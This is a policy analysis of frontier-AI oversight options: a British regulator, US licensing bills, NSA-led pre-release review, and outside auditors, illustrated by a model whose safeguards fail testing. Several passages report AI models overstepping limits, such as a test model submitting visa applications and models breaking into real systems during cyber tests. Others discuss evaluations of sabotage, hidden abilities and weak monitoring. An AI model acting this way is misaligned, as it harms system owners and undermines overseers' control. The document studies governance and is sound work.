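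A new regulator takes time to set up, and AI models improve quickly. Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Chinese open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests, freely downloadable models could soon carry out attacks that only the strongest American model could manage when SAFE passed. That would happen about a year before SAFE's main rules applied.

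The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gave the under secretary 180 days to issue rules on safety frameworks and auditors but hardly provided for an organisation to write them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong commentary, pointed out that a single line in the list of definitions creates the office. Developers' frameworks would have been due a year after the bill passed, even if the rules were poor.

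Keeping the institute as technical adviser is the best reply to this objection. The regulator would need lawyers, investigators and people willing to sign an order, but it could use the institute's testers from its first day. Congress or Parliament could also phase in its powers. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, long before the standards and routine tests were ready. These orders would be cruder than a finished licensing system but much better than waiting for one.

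A law in force can also achieve little if the testers can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this criticism of a framework that would require the US center to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if the center hadn't finished by a deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as the center's capacity allowed. Licensing also needs enough testers, because if nothing can go on sale without approval, a slow regulator holds up safe models along with dangerous ones, and developers will press it to approve models it has barely examined. The Institute for Security and Technology also noted that there are only about five frontier labs, few enough that government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

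The British objection to a new regulator is that it would duplicate existing ones. At least 13 regulators already have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In February, some of them asked the human rights committee for more money and closer cooperation, and warned that legal powers alone would not solve the problem. Another regulator could take staff from the others and argue with them over who handles what.

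That is a fair objection to the committee's broad regulator, which would overlap with the bodies that already cover data protection, discrimination and medical devices. It is much weaker against a small regulator for frontier developers. None of the 13 can examine a general-purpose model before its release or block it, so the new body would duplicate little. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also says the existing system is already "patchy and confused", with nobody coordinating it. In the United States, the White House, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department have all been involved in reviewing models, and a regulator with clear responsibility might reduce the overlap.

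Some supporters of strong rules fear early legislation for a different reason. A weak law can be worse than none if it blocks stronger ones. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten the system. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Large developers also have the most influence while a law is being written, and may shape it to suit themselves.

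The July FRONTIER Act had a less obvious version of the same problem, because it let the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers keep getting more from the same computing power. A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside the law, and the regulator could do nothing about it without going back to Congress.

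Better drafting can fix much of this. The human rights committee's combination of broad principles and codes of practice would let a regulator respond to a new kind of attack without a new act. The July FRONTIER Act required a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks, and let the under secretary revoke an auditor's licence if its methods became obsolete. All three December bills leave state laws in place, which provides some protection against a weak federal law. But these measures give companies less certainty, and a regulator able to rewrite its own rules has the sort of discretion that critics dislike in the British cyber bill. The safeguards that peers wanted for that bill, such as an appeal on the merits, would suit a new regulator too.

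### The example release under a British regulator

Suppose Parliament closes the gaps that Byrne's committee found and creates a small frontier regulator with AISI as its adviser. The developer must then file its safety evidence before release. That evidence includes the finding that the model can break into company networks, so the regulator asks AISI to check the safeguards and uses its legal powers to get AISI the version of the model it needs.

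On day 12, AISI reports to the regulator and the developer that the safeguards fail. The developer objects that the test was unrealistic. With 18 days left, the regulator can ask AISI to repeat the attack without inside knowledge or immunity from account bans. The regulator then compares the result with a limit set before the model was known. If the safeguards still fall short, it can refuse to permit a British release, or perhaps allow a limited one to vetted security firms while the developer makes repairs. The developer gets written reasons and can appeal.

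The human rights committee's model would first raise a harder legal question, which is whether a general-purpose model poses a high risk to human rights and so needs prior approval. The developer might argue that it doesn't. The regulator could answer that an attack on a hospital threatens patients' privacy and possibly their lives. The regulator would probably win, but 30 days is a short time to settle the argument. A code of practice that named autonomous hacking as a high-risk ability would avoid the delay.

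If the developer refuses to cooperate, it can't lawfully release the model in Britain, but it can still release it in America, which would pose the same danger to British networks as under ControlAI's plan. The regulator would therefore need a way to let British defenders use a model it had kept from the public.

### The example release under American licensing

An American licence would bind the company where it builds the model. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could plan to launch in 30 days, but it would need approval first. An independent verification organisation would test the safeguards, and the regulator could ask the US center for a second opinion. If they reported on day 12 that the safeguards failed, the regulator could withhold approval without having to prove that a disaster was coming. The developer would then have to repair the safeguards or persuade the regulator that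 the tests were wrong. If it refused access, it would not get a licence and could not sell the model.

The July version of FRONTIER would put the burden of stopping a release on the government. An auditor who concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, by day 15. The secretary might then struggle to apply the definition, because a model that helps criminals rob one company after another could do enormous damage without any single incident reaching 50 casualties or $1 billion. The release would go ahead unless the secretary thought an attack on a power grid or a hospital network was likely enough to justify an order. In that case, a provisional order on day 15 would hold the model until day 60, and a final order could add another 90 days.

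Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have 18 days from the finding to build its own case and convince a judge. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before the company's own staff began using it, so the dispute would probably have started weeks or months before day one. The developer would have had much more time to repair the safeguards and fewer launch plans to protect.

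## The case for moving testing to national security agencies

All three December bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. Since June, the Trump administration has instead given much of the authority over frontier models to intelligence and defence officials. This proposal is further along than most of its rivals because the administration didn't need a new law to act.

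### Why supporters want security agencies to do the testing

Supporters most fear AI-enabled cyberattacks. In its summary of the president's June order on AI, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that models can find unknown software flaws on their own, write working exploits, and run complex cyber operations with little human input. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen cyber defences and protect critical infrastructure. If the risks from a frontier model are more like those from a foreign hacking unit than those from a consumer product, a measurement agency seems an odd choice to assess it.

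Testers also need access to secret information. To judge how much a model adds to existing threats, they have to know what hostile states can already do and which weaknesses in power grids or military systems remain unfixed. For nuclear and biological weapons, a good test question may itself be classified. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, already has much of the cyber knowledge testers need.

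Security agencies also have suitable places to test models. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Using a model is different from testing it, but the companies have at least accepted that their models can run on those networks.

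The claim about staff is harder to check, because the NSA doesn't publish how many people it could spare. The June order also relied on the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, to bring in more cyber specialists. The scheme had hired only ten people since its launch in December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

National security agencies also have more standing with the president. The US center's tests apparently had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's models. Officials would find it much harder to leave the head of the NSA out of such a decision.

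Standing is probably the best of these arguments, because no law can make a president listen to a civilian director, even if it guarantees the director a place in meetings. The need for secrets justifies giving testers security clearances, but that doesn't require moving them to a security agency. AISI shares what it learns with Britain's security agencies from outside them, and Obernolte's bill would let the US center run classified tests without being moved.

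### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the AI executive order on 2 June 2026. A month earlier, officials had named the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence as possible reviewers, who would get early access to models but could not block them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration considers mandatory pre-release vetting of AI models*. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

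The text, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is the civilian cyber defence agency, build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also work out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
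2. The NSA director makes that determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations defending critical infrastructure can use the model early.

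The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and public release comes after that, so a developer that follows every step would launch later than a simple 30-day review suggests. The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. The order also requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

One section of the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that this disappointed Representative Don Beyer, later a sponsor of the SAFE draft, who objected that companies could still release powerful models.

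Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers nonetheless cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must run its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. This is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but the order gives the agency no way to obtain an unreleased model from a developer that refuses.

The order does not mention the US center. The three lead departments must consult its parent agency, NIST, among others, about the benchmark and the voluntary framework, but the NSA director decides which models qualify and need not consult NIST on that decision. The order also does not entitle the center to see the classified results. The center can continue its unclassified tests, and NIST can continue with the multi-agency task force it announced in May, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes.

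### The framework nobody has published

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. The White House had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. The fullest account is *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly applies to models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, though someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Developers should submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible. A mix of administration officials, rather than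 a single agency, then reviews it, so the NSA may have less control in practice than the order implies.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's employees have limited use of it. This would be a rare restriction on internal deployment. It would also come late, because staff may have been using earlier versions of a launch-ready model for months.

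Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework, including, as Nolan points out, the Chinese models that most worry US officials. The omission makes some sense, since Moonshot is unlikely to give the NSA its next model before release, and anyone can test the weights afterward. American companies that publish weights avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

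### The September pact and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies alongside the order that renamed AI. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

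The accord set no dates for its four commitments, but in early December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these dated commitments involves giving the government a model.

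The dates came from a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up in early October to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War. The task force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

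The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Michael is building a system through which companies will give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders told companies that late notification and a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the leaders discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear how they would enforce this.

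### Whether companies already need approval

If Hashim and colleagues are right that the MONITOR Act would only formalise current practice, the United States already has approval before release in practice, though not in law.

The best evidence comes from 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that Anthropic found the ban so complex to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, and that there had been no earlier sign the government might use export controls this way.

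Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved. The same day, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 8 July OpenAI got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and that the treatment of Anthropic threatens every other developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is on the other side of politics and usually opposes regulation, also used the phrase "de facto licensing".

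There is also evidence against this. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports a White House official's denial that the government was approving releases, though it also describes lists of early customers that needed official approval. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 arrangement temporary. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole reason it cooperated. The best-documented cases also all predate the August framework.

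"Approval before release" describes June and early July well. For December, it is probably more accurate to say that the leading American companies submit their strongest closed models for review and expect trouble if they release one despite an objection. Companies still act on informal requests. The one reported in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) was enough to make AISI lose its early access for a time. The matter would be settled if a company released a model against the reviewers' advice and suffered no consequences, or if one waited months for approval. Because the framework is secret, outsiders might not learn of either event.

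### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, accepts the order's goals and criticises its design. The NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly built or misapplied, nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch the mistake.

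The order spreads the work a little more widely than this suggests, because the Treasury and CISA help to build the benchmark, but the director still makes the final decision. That authority matters a great deal if a covered model can reach only the customers that officials accept, though it would matter little if the label only determined which developers received a polite request for access.

Liu proposes addressing this with federally funded research and development centers, which are laboratories that universities and non-profit organisations run for a government sponsor. The Defense Department would name some of them as third-party assessors, and cleared federal officials would keep the final decision. The government already buys cloud services in a similar way. Under the FedRAMP programme, outside assessors check a product's security and officials decide whether to authorise it.

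The candidate assessors include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have worked on AI and cyber security and have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in whether a particular model gets the label. Liu admits that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold Defense Department contracts.

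This would work well for catching technical mistakes, because a second team that repeats a test often finds what the first missed. It would protect less against political pressure. The centers are independent of OpenAI but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and has been fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company is a "supply chain risk". An assessor could tell the NSA privately that it had misjudged a model without the public ever finding out.

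Liu also suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would be cheaper than her other suggestion and could start sooner. The order contains no such criteria, so a utility that officials turn down cannot know why. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials grant one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other. The current arrangement has no published rule against this.

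### Secrecy, and risks other than hacking

Several critics object to the secrecy itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation said of the August framework that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The British defence think tank RUSI worries in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open political debate.

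Supporters have good reasons to keep the tests secret. Like AISI, the NSA has to stop developers from preparing a model for the tests, and a detailed report on how a model attacks a power grid would help anyone who wanted to attack one. But the administration has also kept secret who reviews a model, how long reviewers have, what happens when the developer disagrees and how many models officials have held back, none of which would be useful to an attacker.

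Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises a problem specific to the NSA, which is that an intelligence agency would do the evaluating. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both jobs, and the agency might prefer to leave some of those flaws unrepaired. The executive order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, but this only partly addresses the problem because it relies on the NSA to pass on what it finds.

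Another weakness is that the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model under the order, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or often deceived its operators.

The administration has begun to look beyond hacking. The Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The US center can also test for biological and chemical risks. But a report does not test models, and the center lacks the NSA's standing and, under the order, has no say in which models qualify for early review. Loss of control fits the arrangement worst, because most research on it happens in companies,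 universities and AISI, so the NSA's classified knowledge gives it little advantage there.

### The example release under security agencies

The example model's hacking ability would almost certainly make it a covered frontier model. The developer hands the model over on day one, and reviewers who know which techniques foreign groups are using this month test it on a secure network. On day 12, they conclude that the safeguards fail.

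The finding reaches the White House quickly, perhaps the same day. The developer is less certain to get the details, because under the order officials share assessments only "as appropriate". If the developer calls the attack unrealistic, the reviewers may know that a hostile state has just used a similar one but be unable to tell engineers who lack clearances. The developer then has 18 days to fix the flaw without a full description of it.

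Nobody has formal authority to delay the launch, but the White House would probably ask for a limited release to approved customers on day 30, as it did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI waited about 12 days for permission to release that model more widely. Hospitals and utilities on the approved list could use such a wait to find their own weak points, which is better than they would get under most of the British proposals.

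The order provides no penalty for a developer that refuses to hand over the model or to wait. The government could impose export controls, but those on Anthropic came three days after it launched Fable 5, and followed a disagreement over a jailbreak, according to RUSI. A similar directive in this case would arrive around day 33, when attackers would already have had the model for three days. It would bar foreign nationals from using the model, but an American criminal could keep using it unless the developer took it offline for everyone.

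The president could also let the launch go ahead, perhaps because the developer is an ally or because the White House wants an American model on sale before a Chinese rival. The NSA's finding would stay classified, so the companies whose networks the model can break into would not know that anyone had warned about it on day 12.

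## The case for outside auditors and a smaller government role

The NSA can keep a finding secret because the government both runs the test and owns the result. Some reformers would instead have private companies and non-profits test frontier models, while the government decided which testers were qualified and read their findings. The July FRONTIER Act, two of the December bills and the plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in November all include a role for outside auditors.

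Others want a small government role because they think AI rules mostly protect the largest companies and slow useful work. They would not expand that role even to license auditors. Their argument depends on who gains from the rules and what the rules would delay. Outside auditing, for its part, works only if auditors can see enough and speak freely.

### Why some reformers prefer private testers

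Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the developer or a firm the developer chose. They point out that nobody relies on a carmaker's own word that its cars are safe. Their account overlooks testing by AISI and the US center, although developers also choose what to show them.

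Garcia and Siegel Singh's case against simply enlarging a government tester is partly legal. They expect neutral technical oversight by government to erode under Supreme Court decisions such as *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The US center's experience in 2026 supports this view, since the White House removed its new leader after four days and officials told it to pause its public reports. A president has much less power over the staff of a private firm.

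Their comparisons with other industries support their case less well. A government agency approves new drugs, and another crash-tests cars. The closest match is financial auditing, which private firms do under an independent board that the government oversees. But those firms check the books against detailed rules that took decades to develop, and AI auditors would also need a defined standard before they could pass or fail a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that outside audits of frontier models would rely on methods and deliverables that do not yet exist. It also noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, the country has no settled definition of such an incident.

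### How the clearinghouse would accredit, pay and assign auditors

If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the next contract. There are only about five frontier developers, so losing one client could mean losing a fifth of the possible work.

Garcia and Siegel Singh would put a federal clearinghouse between the two sides. It would have three main jobs:

- **Accreditation.** The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit the firms that met them and oversee those firms directly.
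- **Payment.** Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, which should also help new auditing firms get started.
- **Assignment.** The clearinghouse would choose which auditor examined which developer.

Assigning auditors to developers, rather than letting developers choose them, probably does the most to keep auditors independent. An auditor who fails a model doesn't have to worry about getting the next job, because the developer doesn't award it. The developer also can't shop around for a more lenient firm.

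The main weakness is that participation is opt-in, so a developer with doubts about its safeguards can stay out and hire a friendlier firm, even though one that trusts its safeguards has something to gain from a neutral audit. Either joining has to bring some benefit, such as government contracts, cheaper insurance or protection in court, or Congress has to make it compulsory.

The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so the court decisions that worry Garcia and Siegel Singh would apply to it too. A White House that disliked a finding could press the clearinghouse to drop the auditor or send a more lenient one next time. This pressure would be harder to hide than an order to a government tester, because the auditor would know about it and not work for the president.

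### Licensed verifiers and who pays when they are wrong

A second design lets the developer choose its verifier and relies on government licensing to keep the verifier honest. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license private regulators able to achieve them, and require companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on what Hashim and colleagues call "independent verification organizations".

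Competition could produce better tests, but it could also produce easier ones, as Charlie Bullock feared would happen with the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. A licence helps only if the government can tell when a verifier has become lax. It could check by having AISI or the US center run unannounced retests on a sample of models that verifiers had already passed. The institutes would then need fewer staff than if they tested everything, but those staff would still need to be very good.

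Liability can give developers a reason to submit to an audit. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers certified by a licensed private body a defence against some injury claims. Such a defence would be valuable to developers. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI already faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence.

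A complete defence shifts the losses from a bad audit onto the victims. A milder rule would treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, and let victims show otherwise.

It is also hard to decide how liable auditors themselves should be. An auditor that can't be sued has little to lose from careless work beyond its reputation and its licence. But a firm that earned a few million dollars from an audit could never pay for an attack that cost a billion, and few firms would take the work if the law held them liable for the full amount. The most workable compromise seems to be to hold auditors liable for careless or dishonest audits, up to a limit that an insurer would cover.

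Each of these rules depends on a record of what the developer knew and when. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the July FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argued that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Without such records, an auditor who arrives after a failure has to work from whatever the company kept.

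### The deadline of 31 December

American developers will have auditors before Congress settles any of this. Each of the six companies that signed the September accord is to have an outside auditor by the end of December, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House published the commitment on 3 December through its Rapid Response 47 account on X. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

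The accord gives these auditors a potentially wide job. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they are to assess whether a company's controls work, and that those controls should cover a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment. An auditor could therefore look at internal deployment, which a test shortly before release tends to miss. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which should make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds.

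This is very different from the clearinghouse. The company hires the auditor, and the accord gives the government no list of accredited auditors to hire from. Outsiders should find out soon after New Year whether each company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to learn whether the auditor can test an unreleased model or only read the company's paperwork.

Trump doubted that outsiders could do much, telling reporters it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models. The best evidence on whether they can comes from METR, a California non-profit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

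### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR's early reviews in 2026 showed that an outside body could disagree with a developer in public. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic then argued in another report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published this review in May, by which time it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It posted its original and updated reviews together so that readers could see what had changed.

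The October review is the most revealing. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July, based on a series of claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

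The three reviewers had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Somebody who read only the public report, however carefully, would have come away with too favourable a view. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders private access.

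The reviewers' access was still limited. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its systems without testing the systems. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften a draft before anyone asks. The published criticism suggests that this didn't happen much here, but another reviewer might be more timid.

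The terms had improved by the next review. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as its private report. The company could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research, which readers could not have learned from a verdict of "low risk" alone.

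Preparing for an audit can also uncover problems. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

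The same episode shows a risk of using private testers. All four break-ins happened in tests built by one outside evaluation partner, where a misconfiguration had left a supposedly closed simulation connected to the internet. AISI's accident in August shows that government testers make similar mistakes. An accreditation standard should probably cover the safety of the tests as well as their accuracy.

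METR's reviews of Anthropic show what one willing company allowed one evaluator to do. They provide little evidence of how an auditor would fare at a company that hired it only to meet a deadline.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who will tell them what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

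The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the way it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

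Both sides could be partly right, since a company has real secrets and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But whatever OpenAI intended, the next researcher who gets a difficult question from an outside evaluator will remember what happened to these three. An auditor whose contract promises full access may still hear only what staff feel safe saying.

A law could reduce this problem by listing what employees may tell an accredited auditor and protecting them when they do. In return, the auditor would need to keep trade secrets confidential. Without such a law, each company's confidentiality policy determines what an auditor can learn in practice, and the company can decide after a conversation that an employee disclosed too much.

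### Regulatory capture and the case against a larger role

Amodei's November plan would go well beyond audits by giving the government power to block risky training. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry steers regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they expect to shape it.

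The charge is easy to apply to frontier AI. A company with billions in revenue would spend only a small share of it on an audit, a safety framework and a team of lawyers, but the same expenses could bankrupt a smaller rival. The large companies also employ most of the people who understand the subject, so they will help to write any rule, as Anthropic did when it circulated a draft bill to Congress. If that rule makes it slow and expensive to compete with them, they will benefit considerably from the oversight they called for.

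People who favour markets add that rules soon become outdated, while companies can change a shared standard in weeks. According to Duball, Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the September accord as a path towards self-regulation, although he thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. On the pro-market view, officials with wide powers tend to impose measures like the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down two models, and they rarely consider the defenders who lose a useful model.

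This is a serious argument, and the risk of capture should shape how Congress writes any rule, but it is less convincing as a reason to have no rule. The July FRONTIER Act would have required yearly audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI, which would have exempted most start-ups. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry opposition makes it less likely that big companies wrote the draft for themselves, though "industry" includes many firms with opposing interests.

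A government that avoids formal rules can also favour large firms. Nolan reported that the secret August framework came out of a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and smaller labs complained about it. Private talks with the biggest developers look at least as open to capture as a public bill that their competitors can read and oppose.

Companies and investors can also use their influence to prevent rules. According to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing the May draft of his AI order, which included a 90-day review, after the industry and Sacks objected. Sacks may have been right about the 90 days, but he is an investor, and his advice should be treated with as much suspicion as a developer's.

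Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for qualified outside assessors, but says governments should be required to test models at the true frontier before release, because their expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable there. Sacks could reply that a company of Microsoft's size has an interest in saying that. But anyone can check Microsoft's reason, and it is the main difficulty for a system that leaves all testing to private firms, because an auditor without security clearance can't compare a model's attacks with classified ones.

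A smaller federal role might also leave the rules to California, which passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how the state applies that law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Companies that want a single, light national standard may instead face a stricter one set by California.

### The example release under an audit regime

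Suppose Congress has set up the clearinghouse and made frontier developers use it. The clearinghouse assigned an auditor to the developer months ago, so on day one the auditor knows the company's systems and gets a version of the model without safeguards. On day 12 the auditor tells the developer and the clearinghouse that the safeguards fail. Government officials can read the finding the same day.

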